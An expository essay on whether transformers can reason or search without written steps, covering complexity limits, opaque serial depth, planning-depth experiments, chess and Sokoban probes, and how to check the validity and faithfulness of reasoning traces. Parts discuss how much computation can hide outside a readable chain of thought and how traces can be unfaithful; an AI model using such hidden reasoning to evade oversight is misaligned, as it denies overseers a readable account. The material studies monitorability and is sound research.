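A variant works on a shuffled list such as the rivers. It starts by linking each place to the one its water flows into, and in each round it replaces every place's link with the link of the place it points to. At first, the Pegnitz points to the Regnitz, the Regnitz to the Main, the Main to the Rhine and the Rhine to the North Sea, which points to itself. After one round, the Pegnitz points to the Main and the Main to the North Sea. After the second, the Pegnitz points to the North Sea.

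This procedure deduces the right answer, but it hardly searches. It updates every river in every round, including the Neckar, whatever the question is. A correct answer to a sixteen-step question is therefore weak evidence that a model went through sixteen states in order, even if the model couldn't have memorised the answer.

Pairing works less well when rules have several premises. In the earlier example, "a gives c" and "c gives d" combine into "a gives d". But "a and b give c" and "c and d give e" combine into "a, b and d give e", which is longer than either. After a few more rounds, there can be a great many combined rules, some with a great many premises. Deduction with such rules is P-complete, meaning that if it had a very shallow circuit, every problem in P would have one too. Most theorists think that no such circuit exists. So although a program can work through Horn rules one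 after another in linear time, working in parallel probably can't shorten the process drastically. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, mention a planning problem with the same property: choosing the best actions when their effects are partly random.

### Which limits depend on unproved conjectures

The usual test case for transformers is easier than that. Suppose five books stand on a shelf, and each instruction rearranges them by an even number of swaps. There are 60 such rearrangements, and together they form the group A5. Given a list of n instructions, the task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. The obvious method is to track the order of the books after every instruction. Another is to combine neighboring instructions in pairs, since two rearrangements in a row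 are equivalent to a single one, and repeat until only one is left. This takes about log n rounds, so the problem is in NC1.

A fixed number of layers doesn't allow log n rounds once n is large. Some tasks don't need that many rounds. If the instructions turned a dial with 60 positions, the order of the turns wouldn't matter, and a circuit could add them up, which TC0 allows. With the books, the order does matter, and nobody has found a constant-depth method or proved that none exists. He and colleagues explain that the A5 problem lies outside TC0 if and only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which is an open question.

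The broader claim that written steps let a transformer solve more problems depends only on the weaker assumption that TC0 is smaller than P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the larger classes as "believed to be significantly more powerful" than TC0.

The limits that rest on TC0 ≠ NC1 remain conditional, although AI systems settled many open problems in 2026. In October, OpenAI released proofs for hundreds of them. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists among these a proof that random choices add nothing to what a computer can do with a very small memory. That result shows that two classes are equal, so it doesn't help to show that TC0 and NC1 differ. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. The Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that this doesn't imply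 the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits, which may be much more powerful. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), also from November, still treats it as unknown whether the circuit classes above NC1 differ from one another. P versus NP was still open in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Some limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass have been proved without relying on a conjecture. A forward pass with constant precision can't compute parity for all input lengths, because mathematicians proved decades ago that AC0 circuits can't. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit that also holds at higher precision. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) credits it as the first unconditional limit for this kind of transformer. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence,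 given as tables in the input. For any fixed L, a transformer with L layers can do this in one pass only if the width of its layers grows as a power of the input length, but a much narrower one can do it with a chain of thought.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow while the network stays the same. They don't rule out a model answering any particular question of a particular length. He and colleagues point out that for any single input length, a large enough circuit can be a lookup table containing every answer. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict the number of steps at which a given model will fail.

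### How much can happen between two tokens?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the longest computation that a system can do without passing through a step that people can read. They measure it in real models by treating the whole system as a circuit and marking some points as interpretable, such as the tokens of the question, the chain of thought and the answer. They then look for the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing.

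Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that does the same task gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network itself is such a circuit. Each multiplication, addition of two numbers or simple function of one number counts as one operation. Adding more numbers takes several operations in sequence, because they are combined in pairs like the sixteen links, so a sum of 4 numbers has depth 2 and a sum of 1,024 has depth 10. The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer has depth 2 (multiply, then apply the unit's function), the second has depth 4 because it also sums four numbers, and the output has depth 3 (multiply, then sum four numbers), for a total depth of 9.

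For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same counting gives upper bounds from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest, when each processes the longest text it accepts. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the text from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens therefore adds only 20 operations to a path of more than 11,000.

Other designs behave very differently. L is the number of layers, and D is the number of values each layer holds for a token.

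| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most like |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| System with a lasting memory that people can't read | no limit |

A recurrent network's depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, because each hidden state depends on the one before. A model that feeds its internal vectors back in as "thoughts", instead of tokens, also gains much depth if people can't interpret those vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

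The figure of 11,662 doesn't mean that Gemma could take thousands of steps in an argument between two tokens, because one lookup of a fact may use several layers, and each layer accounts for a hundred or more of these operations. The count also depends on a judgement about which points are interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose asking whether someone could answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or whether training pushed it to resemble human writing. They warn that the second test becomes less reliable as developers do more reinforcement learning, which rewards a chain of thought for being useful rather than readable.

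### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues measure tasks instead of models. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on it. A transformer run a constant number of times is such a circuit, so no transformer can score above the ceiling without a chain of thought, however its developers trained it. The ceiling also applies if the model writes a chain of thought and someone replaces it with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content.

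For the A5 problem with random instructions, the ceiling is barely above 1/60, the accuracy of guessing, if the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 holds (strictly, in a version that covers every large n). This is a much stronger statement than that shallow circuits fail on some inputs. The proof shows that a circuit slightly better than guessing could be turned into one that is always right. Write the instructions as g₁, …, g_n, choose random rearrangements h₀, …, h_n, and replace each g_i with

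h_{i−1}⁻¹ g_i h_i

where h⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes h. In the product of the new list, each h_i in the middle meets its own inverse and disappears. If the original product is y, the new one is h₀⁻¹ y h_n, and anyone who knows h₀ and h_n can recover y from it. The new list looks completely random, so even the hardest list of instructions can take the form of an average one. By disguising the list in many different ways and comparing the results, one can turn a small advantage over guessing into the right answer. All the disguised copies can run in parallel, so the combined circuit still has constant depth.

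He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. When the models wrote down the running product after every instruction, they got every length up to 128 right. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

Models without a chain could follow only the beginning of a long list. With 2 layers they kept track of about 8 instructions, with 4 layers about 30, and with 8 layers about 110. This is roughly 4, 8 and 14 instructions per layer, so the networks can't have handled just one instruction per layer. They must have combined several at once, as in the pairing method, though the experiment doesn't show how.

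Depth explains one of the results less well. He and colleagues also trained models to write down only every second, fourth or later running product, and none of these models did better than guessing. A 4-layer network that can follow about 30 instructions in one pass should easily combine two, so the problem was probably in training. He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain with half as many steps as instructions also grows with the input, and it didn't help.

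### What models answer without a chain of thought

Large models also don't always learn to do what their networks have room for. He and colleagues described the A5 problem to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object, with a table of what each rotation does. With its full chain of thought, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, named the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With no chain, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3% at any length, even though four lookups in a row should fit easily into a network with dozens of layers. The models did equally badly on versions of the task that a TC0 circuit can solve, such as the one equivalent to the dial, so the limits of TC0 circuits can't explain the failure.

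Models can solve some school mathematics problems without writing out their steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early experiment that trained a model with 6 billion parameters to answer GSM8K problems without intermediate steps, and accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of four newer open-weight models, the models still got between 13% and 33% of MATH-500 right, and the largest did best. He and colleagues interpret these correct answers as what the models can solve without serial computation. But the models may have memorized some of the answers, since the problems have been on the internet for years, and a forward pass through dozens of layers can also do a fair amount of serial computation.

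Questions that combine known facts provide clearer evidence. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model had to answer immediately. It needed to know that Tesla died at 86 and that radon has atomic number 86. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly and 34% of those with three steps, but no model did much better than chance with four. The model is unlikely to have learned the answer from a text that mentions Tesla and radon together, so it probably found the number internally and used it. The whale example has the same structure, with "mammals" in place of 86.

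Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans had earlier trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as whom a fictional person married and where the spouse was born. The models learned each fact and could combine two of them in a chain of thought, but without a chain of thought they did no better than chance at naming the spouse's birthplace. They could answer without writing out steps when only one of the two facts was invented, or when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document.

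One possible explanation is that the network looks up facts in particular layers. If it finds the spouse's name only after the layer that stores the spouse's birthplace, it can't use the name to look up the birthplace. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by taking questions a model had got wrong and copying its internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which often produced the right answer. Writing out the intermediate result has a similar effect, because the model then processes it from the first layer. Well-known facts may be easier to combine because repetition in training has made them available in more layers, but that explanation is a guess.

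### How many steps ahead can a model plan?

A model knows some facts better than others, so factual questions are a poor measure of how many steps it can take. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used puzzles with an exact number of steps. Each puzzle is a star, with several branches of equal length extending from a centre. The model is given a list of connections, the centre and the end of one branch, and has to name the first point after the centre on that branch.

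Suppose one branch runs from the centre through 7 and 1 to 5, another runs through 4 and 9 to 2, and the target is 5. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model can't tell whether to start with 7 or 4. It has to work back from 5 to 1, then from 1 to 7. Xu and colleagues call this a depth of 3 because the branch has three points after the centre, though working backwards takes only two lookups.

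The researchers trained each model except GPT-5.4 on puzzles of a single depth and rewarded it only for the final answer, so it couldn't build up from easy puzzles to hard ones. GPT-5.4 could not be trained this way, so they gave it examples in the prompt instead and turned off its hidden reasoning.

| Model and preparation | Greatest depth with above-chance results |
|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers, trained from scratch | 3 |
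| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the puzzles | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, trained on the puzzles | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best trained models, tested on deeper puzzles than they trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the backward steps | 20 (the deepest tested) |

"Above chance" is a lenient standard, since a model met it by scoring detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. The puzzles are much easier with written steps, as the models in the last row needed only 20 training updates.

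The limit is on a puzzle's depth, not its size. Models that handled much larger, shallower puzzles failed on one with two branches and a depth of 6, which has only 13 points. Transformers can represent solutions to deeper puzzles. Xu and colleagues cite work by Abulhair Saparov and others in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly after training on a mixture of shallow and deep puzzles. Models that never learned depths of 6, 7 or 8 when trained on them directly could also solve some puzzles of those depths after training on shallower ones. If a model gets credit only when every step is right, it may never find a partial method that training could improve.

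This makes it risky to treat a depth of seven or eight as a fixed property of language models. A developer could probably raise that depth by training a model on increasingly deep puzzles, and models stronger than GPT-5.4 have appeared since. But ordinary training on text and final answers doesn't seem to produce long internal plans easily. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than GPT-4o overall, yet without examples in the prompt it planned only one step further.

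The small transformer's attention also suggests how it found the answer. When it solved puzzles with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the connections along the correct branch, moving from the target back towards the centre in successive layers. When it failed, its attention was spread almost evenly. When the trained Qwen2.5-7B made mistakes on deeper puzzles, 95% of its wrong answers were later points on the correct branch. The model appears to have followed the path backwards and run out of layers, or of learned steps, before reaching the start. This is a sequence of intermediate states that depend on one another, so it meets at least part of the search definition even though the model wrote out no steps.

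### Look-ahead in chess networks

Examples from chess are better studied, because traditional chess programs search in a separate, visible part of their code. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used ten million games to train a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The network scores each legal move in a single forward pass, and a program plays the highest-scoring one. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

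This network plays well without a search program, but Stockfish searched to produce every evaluation in the network's training data. The network may have learned to recognise what such a search would find, like the master in Chase and Simon's account. Its chess rating alone can't show whether it also looks ahead internally.

Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for direct evidence in Leela Chess Zero, another strong chess network. They tested its move-choosing network on puzzles in which the best first move depends on a later one, without the search program that normally accompanies it. When they disrupted the network's internal activity on the square of that later move, its choice of first move often changed. Disrupting most other squares had much less effect. The researchers also trained a probe, a small model that takes the network's internal values as input, to predict the network's best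 move two turns ahead. The probe was right 92% of the time in positions with a single clearly best line.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, because the researchers changed the internal representation of a future move and saw the effect on the present one. They don't establish that the network compares alternatives and abandons bad ones. In 2025, Diogo Cruz reported signs that the same network represents positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varied a lot between positions. The network also has little scope for a halting condition, because it runs the same fixed stack of layers for every position. At most, it can settle on a move early and carry it unchanged through the remaining layers.

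### Search in recurrent networks

A recurrent network can repeat the same layers as often as necessary, so it can apply more computation to a harder problem. In 2022, Arpit Bansal and colleagues trained such networks on small mazes, 9 squares by 9, and found that they could solve mazes of 59 by 59 when the layers were repeated more times. The networks could hardly have done this by memorising typical mazes, so they must have learned a step that they could usefully repeat.

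The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no search program and no instructions to plan. They trained probes to predict, from the network's internal activity, where it would push each box. The probes showed a plan forming as the network repeated its computation. The network extended paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and could change a path that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered the plan, the network usually followed the altered version. It also solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move.

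This is search in the narrower sense, because the network tries alternatives and drops them, all without writing any text. The evidence is stronger than for Cui and Ye's latent model, which sometimes moved away from a candidate answer, because the altered plans show that the internal states control what the network does next. However, Sokoban is a small environment, and probes can find only what researchers think to look for. Nobody has produced an equally complete account of an internal search in a large language model.

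### Does the definition need the word "explicit"?

Nwadike and colleagues are right to leave visibility out of their definition of reasoning. If reasoning had to be explicit, the Sokoban network would not be reasoning, though it builds a plan step by step, revises it and acts on it, and neither would a person who silently traces the Pegnitz to the North Sea. The theorems of He and colleagues give another reason not to require explicit steps. Their proofs also hold if each forward pass sends the next one a vector instead of a token. A vector can carry far more information, but on a maximally serial task the number of passes still has to grow with the input. Two systems could therefore go through equivalent states in the same order, one in words and one in vectors, and it would be arbitrary to say that only the first was reasoning.

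The case for requiring written steps is stronger in tests. Researchers can look for search inside a network, but the chess and Sokoban studies each took a long investigation of one network on one game. They also needed access to the network's internal values, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. A written trace is much easier to collect.

How much a tester can infer from a missing trace depends on the problem. If a transformer answers the Tesla question immediately, it may well have gone through 86, and a tester who gave credit only for written steps would miss that step. If it had to follow several hundred random rearrangements of the books, more than its layers could handle, it would need intermediate tokens to do better than guessing. A tester who wants to make the model write out its steps should choose problems that are long and don't reduce to counting. Problems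 whose rules have several premises work well, because pairing helps much less with them than with a simple chain. The tester also has to know that the system is a standard transformer and that its developer isn't hiding some of its tokens or passing vectors between steps.

Even on such problems, the results of He and colleagues show that the computation has to go through the tokens, but not that the tokens have to be readable or mean the same thing to a person as they do in the model's computation.

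## How can the written steps be checked?

When a model writes readable steps, a tester can check whether the steps are correct without knowing how the model arrived at its answer. Nwadike and colleagues rank final-answer scores as the weakest evidence for claims about reasoning, unchecked traces as only a little better, and traces with verified steps as the strongest.

### Two ways to score a trace

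They propose two measures of validity. Let v_{j,t} be 1 if step t of trace j passes the check and 0 if it fails. For N traces, where trace j has T_j steps:

step validity rate = (1/N) Σ_j (1/T_j) Σ_t v_{j,t}

verified solution rate = (1/N) Σ_j Π_t v_{j,t}

The step validity rate is the share of steps that pass, averaged over traces. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step passes, because the step scores in a trace are multiplied and a single 0 makes the product 0. If a model writes two ten-step traces, one flawless and one with a single error, its step validity rate is 95% and its verified solution rate is 50%.

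The gap between the step validity rate and the share of traces without errors grows with trace length. If each step passes 95% of the time, independently of the others, the step validity rate is 95% at any length, but only about 60% of ten-step traces (0.95^10) and 8% of fifty-step traces (0.95^50) have no failed steps. Real errors tend to cluster, since one wrong number spoils the later steps that use it, so more real traces will be free of errors than this calculation suggests for the same step validity rate.

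A checker's false alarms add up in the same way. If a checker wrongly fails one correct step in a hundred, it rejects about 40% of fully correct fifty-step traces. A model that writes long traces can therefore get a lower verified solution rate than one that writes short traces, even if neither makes mistakes.

The step validity rate is less sensitive to length but easier to inflate. A ten-step trace with one error scores 90%, and adding ten lines that restate the question raises this to 95%. Splitting the correct steps into smaller ones also raises the rate. Neither change raises the verified solution rate.

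A trace that proves the wrong thing can also get full marks on both measures. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a problem in which GPT-3.5 had to decide whether "Fiona is not big" followed from some premises. The model's steps and final answer were all correct, but the steps showed that Anne is big and proved nothing about Fiona. Nwadike and colleagues' definition of validity excludes such a trace, because it requires the steps to agree with the conclusion. Their formulas exclude it only if the tester also checks whether the steps together support the answer.

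### Dead ends and wrong steps

A real search contains dead ends, and a measure that fails a trace for any wrong step can penalize them. Suppose a model is asked which of 5, 6 and 7 satisfies x² + x = 42, and writes three lines.

| Line | Correct? | Needed to show that 6 works? | Needed to show that only 6 works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose x = 5. Then x² + x = 30, so 5 fails. | yes | no | yes |
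| Suppose x = 7. Then x² + x = 54, so 7 fails. | no, the sum is 56 | no | yes |
| Suppose x = 6. Then x² + x = 42, so 6 works. | yes | yes | yes |

The step validity rate is 67% and the verified solution rate is 0. A cruder checker would also fail the first line because x isn't 5, but 5 was only a supposition, and the line reaches a dead end without making a mistake. The second line does contain a mistake, which is harmless if the question asks only for a number that works. But a proof that no other number on the list works has to rule out 7, so the mistake would leave a gap in it.

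Many current checkers handle this badly. A process reward model is a neural network trained to score each step of a solution. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models on maths solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some had no errors, and others had errors that the writer later corrected.

| Process reward model | Judged correct, no errors | Judged correct, errors later corrected |
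|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues count the lower figures as failures. But under the verified solution rate, every solution in the last column should fail, since each contains a wrong step. This rule seems too strict here, because noticing and repairing mistakes is a large part of searching well.

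Two proposed labelling rules cover the steps that follow an error. A step that builds on the error is wrong, even if it would be fine by itself, while a step that corrects the error or starts afresh without it is right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes an instruction to mark a step as incorrect if later steps had to repair it, even when the final answer is right. Under these rules, recovering from an error raises the step validity rate, but the verified solution rate for that solution is still 0.

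To accept such a trace, a checker has to distinguish conjectures that the model tried and dropped from steps that the final argument relies on. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by turning the trace into a tree. A language model first labels what each step does, such as assuming a hypothesis, deriving a result, verifying a result or closing a branch. An ordinary program then attaches each result to the one it depends on. The path from the root to the final answer contains the results that led to that answer, and abandoned branches lie off the path.

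In one example, Qwen3-8B split a logic puzzle into two cases at step 66, contradicted its own assumption for Case 1 at step 90, and correctly closed that case at step 112. A process reward model passed step 90 and flagged step 112. Across three kinds of puzzle, human annotators agreed with 78% of ARBOR's flags for unsupported deductions, but with only 9% of the process reward model's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the process reward model was trained on mathematics and the test included logic puzzles and planning.

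ARBOR's path can also leave out steps that matter. When a model reaches its answer by ruling out Case 1, the path omits the refutation of Case 1 because it is on a closed branch, even though the conclusion depends on it. A checker for deductions would have to include such branches whenever the argument works by elimination. ARBOR also needs a formal description of each task and a program that can check whether a solution is still reachable, which are possible for puzzles but not for most arguments in ordinary prose.

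A tester could report the verified solution rate twice, once checking every step and once checking only the steps the answer relies on. The difference would show how many traces contain errors only in steps the model dropped.

Exploration can also make a model less accurate, though. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured the share of steps in abandoned branches for ten reasoning models, with 16 traces per question. Among traces for the same question, those with a smaller share were more often right, for every model and in both mathematics and science. A lucky first choice could explain this, since it would lead to both a short trace and a right answer. But when they cut the failed branches out of traces with wrong answers, the models became substantially more accurate, so the abandoned attempts had apparently been misleading later steps. This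 is a good reason to measure dead ends, but not to count them as invalid steps.

Using such scores as training rewards could also discourage models from exploring. *CRoS* (2026) examines a reward that encourages a model's answer to change when someone inserts mistakes into its trace. With that reward, 31% of steps were exploratory, compared with 80% when training rewarded only the outcome, and the share of traces with any self-correction fell from 18% to 12%. The reward was meant to improve faithfulness, not validity, but rewarding flawless traces would give a model a similar reason to stop trying out ideas in its trace.

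### What different checkers miss

Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible and regard the verdict of a judge with a rubric as weaker evidence. Recomputing every calculation in a trace doesn't show whether it was the right calculation to do. In the earlier dolphin problem, "16 × 12 = 192 inches" passes an arithmetic check even though four of the sixteen remoras have left. Similarly, "Ann sits at the first table" may pass a constraint check because it breaks none of the host's rules, even if it doesn't follow from them. Replaying a log of tool calls confirms what each program returned, but not that the model understood the result.

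Proof assistants check each inference. In Lean, which many mathematicians use, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. This is the strongest check available, and the main remaining risk is that the formal theorem doesn't mean what people think. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless statement about differences can be easier to prove than the intended one. If the formal assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything from them. Someone therefore has to read the theorem and its definitions, but doesn't have to read the proof.

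A Lean proof also gives little evidence of how the model found it. Lean has commands that search for small proofs automatically, and these can fill gaps the model couldn't have filled itself. Finished proofs, including those AI systems have found for open problems, usually contain no dead ends. Scoring them avoids the conflict with exploration because they omit most of the search.

Most traces are in prose, which an automated prover can't process. Zheng and colleagues built MATP, which uses GPT-4o to translate the premises, steps and conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language that can express "all" and "some". A prover called Vampire tests each step by assuming that the premises are true and the step is false. If it finds a contradiction, the step follows from the premises. MATP then tests whether the correct steps alone imply the conclusion. A trace can therefore contain a wrong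 step and still count as containing a sound proof. A search requires roughly this separation between wrong steps and the proof.

On two datasets in simple, artificial English, MATP's labels for individual steps scored 94 and 91 out of 100 against human labels. GPT-4o scored 48 and 49 when it judged the steps directly. On FOLIO, which uses more natural English, MATP failed to process 32% of the traces and scored 84 on the rest.

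Most failures came from translation. One model had written "A pet dog is a type of pet", which is trivially true. GPT-4o translated it as "all dogs are pets", which didn't follow from the premises, so MATP marked a correct step as unproven. Elsewhere GPT-4o omitted the "not both" in "either a plant or an animal", and left out the fact that a group of singers was a boy band, which was needed to prove the conclusion. MATP catches some of these errors by translating again when its verdict on the conclusion disagrees with the answer key. This requires an answer key and can't catch a bad translation that happens to give the expected verdict.

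MATP also has two weaknesses that better translation wouldn't fix. Before checking anything, it deletes sentences with words such as "possible" or "contradict". This removes speculation, but it could also remove the key line of a proof by contradiction. It also tests each step against the original premises instead of the steps before it, so it accepts any step that Vampire can prove from the premises, however much reasoning the trace skips. Under the published algorithm, a trace that only stated the correct conclusion would pass, because the conclusion follows from the premises and implies itself.

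Process reward models need no translation, but their accuracy is limited by the labels they were trained on. People have labelled some training sets by hand, which is expensive. A common substitute is the Monte Carlo method, in which a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if the continuations reach the right answer. The label therefore depends partly on the model's ability, since a strong model can recover from a bad step and a weak one can fail after a good step. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with two different models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

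### Flawed solutions with correct answers

The easiest checker to use is a language model that reads the trace and judges it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges detect bad reasoning when the answer is right. The researchers took maths problems and sound solutions from GSM8K, MATH and the newer ProcessBench, and damaged them in four ways without changing the answer.

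- **Missing premises (258 items):** They deleted a fact from the question, so the solution uses information that nobody gave.
- **Missing reasoning (228):** They cut an essential step from the solution.
- **Shuffled reasoning (259):** They put the steps in random order.
- **Circular reasoning (256):** They had Gemini 3 Flash write solutions that assert the answer in academic language without working it out.

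They checked all 1,001 items by hand. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six worked examples. Any score below 3 counted as detecting a flaw. For comparison, 195 American adults did the same task on a smaller set taken from GSM8K, the easiest source.

| Grader | Flawed solutions detected |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| People | 74.5% |
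| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| o1 | 25.2% |

The other four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra) scored between Fable 5 and o1. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5.4 a score of 47.9%.

The models had trouble grading solutions in which bad reasoning led to a correct answer. General leniency alone doesn't explain this, because they gave full marks to at least 90% of the sound solutions but to no more than 2.6% of those in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

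People solved 80.8% of the problems themselves, so they were only about 6 points worse at detecting flaws than at solving problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved at least 94.7% of its problems, so its gap was about 16 points or more. But people also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, compared with less than 10% for the models, so they may have caught some of the flawed ones just because they were readier to mark down any solution. The two best models detected more flaws than people did, on a set that included harder problems, so not all reasoning models have this weakness.

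Models trained to judge individual steps also missed many flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models, along with Jev, a model for grading whole solutions, and the four detected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detected 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suggest that such models score a step as sound if it looks right by itself, and don't give enough weight to whether the earlier steps support it. They also suspect the Monte Carlo labels, because a model that can easily fill a gap will still reach the right answer, so the step after the gap gets a good label.

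### Does a correct answer bias the judge?

Sun and colleagues argue that it does, and offer three kinds of evidence. They first had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify what the judges wrote while grading. Judges often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answer matched, then overlooked or excused the flaw. Human labels agreed with these classifications only about three quarters of the time, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

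The second kind of evidence comes from inside open-weight models. In GPT-oss-20B, a probe was about 89% accurate at telling sound solutions from flawed ones that the model rejected. The same probe was right less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model accepted, as if the model represented them as sound. As the model wrote its evaluation, the probe's estimate of the probability that the solution was valid rose from about 50% to over 80%.

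However, the results for one type of flaw, shuffled steps, complicate this. Another probe, trained on all the groups, identified 84% of the shuffled solutions, while GPT-oss-20B rejected only 23%. The probe must therefore have identified most of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. The model may well detect that the steps are out of order but not count that as an error.

In the third test, Sun and colleagues changed a model's internal activity. They took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and added one to the final answer, which made it wrong. They recorded the model's activity at the altered answer and copied it into a run on the original text. Across four open-weight models, this changed the model's verdict from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases.

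This is good evidence that the verdict depends heavily on the answer, but weaker evidence that a right answer hides the flaw, because any competent grader should reject a wrong answer. In one of the examples, the judge changed its verdict because it found a wrong coefficient, and still didn't object to the circular argument. A better measure would be how often a judge points out the original flaw once the answer looks wrong.

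### Is a missing step always a flaw?

The scores also depend on what counts as a flaw. Sun and colleagues give separate results for the open-weight models.

| Flaw | Detected by GPT-oss-20B | Detected by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 100% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 50.0% |

Few people would defend a circular solution or an invented premise. Whether missing or shuffled steps count as errors is more debatable, and solutions with these flaws make up almost half the dataset. A grader that caught every circular solution and invented premise but accepted every solution with missing or shuffled steps would score 51%, about the same as GPT-5.

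In one item, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that he has 60 − 20 = 40 miles left after the first stop, then skips 40 − 15 = 25 and continues, "So, Henry traveled 25 miles between his first and second stops." DeepSeek R1 identified the missing step but gave full marks on the grounds that the student had "internally used the 15-mile information". Many teachers would do the same. People scored close to chance on items with missing steps. The rubric warned against logical leaps, but none of its six examples showed one.

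As Boghossian points out, the right size of step depends on the thinker, so the solution is a good argument for a reader who can subtract 15 from 40. It is weaker evidence of what the writer did, because someone who had copied the answer 25 could have written the same lines. A test of reasoning needs that evidence, so its graders have reason to be stricter than a teacher would be.

The tester should set a limit on the size of each step in advance and tell the model. In arithmetic, the limit could be one operation per line. In logic, it could be one application of a listed rule, as in the proofs that Opedal and colleagues checked, or any inference that doesn't require a temporary supposition, which is the lowest level in D'Agostino and Floridi's hierarchy. Without a limit, two careful graders can give the same trace different validity scores without either making a mistake.

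The tester must also decide whether to accept steps that are out of order. One solution in the dataset begins by adding 22 and 11 hours of television, and derives those two numbers only later. Every sum is correct, and MATP would probably accept the solution, since MATP tests each step against the original premises. The order hardly matters if the tester wants to know whether the conclusion follows, but it matters a great deal if the trace is supposed to record a search, because the first line uses two results that the solver hasn't reached yet.

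## Did the answer come from the written steps?

Every step in a trace can be correct and in the right order even if the model got its answer some other way. A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Faithfulness is separate from validity, so a faithful trace can be full of mistakes if the model relied on them.

A trace can be unfaithful because it includes steps the model didn't use or leaves out something it did use. Changing the steps can expose unused ones, but it won't reveal an influence that was left out of the trace.

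### Changing a step

Suppose a shop has three boxes of four cups each, plus five loose cups, and the question is how many cups it has. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 + 5 = 17", then answers 17. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing such a trace by changing a step that the answer should depend on and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A tester can change the 12 to 13, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model answers 18, its answer depends on that step.

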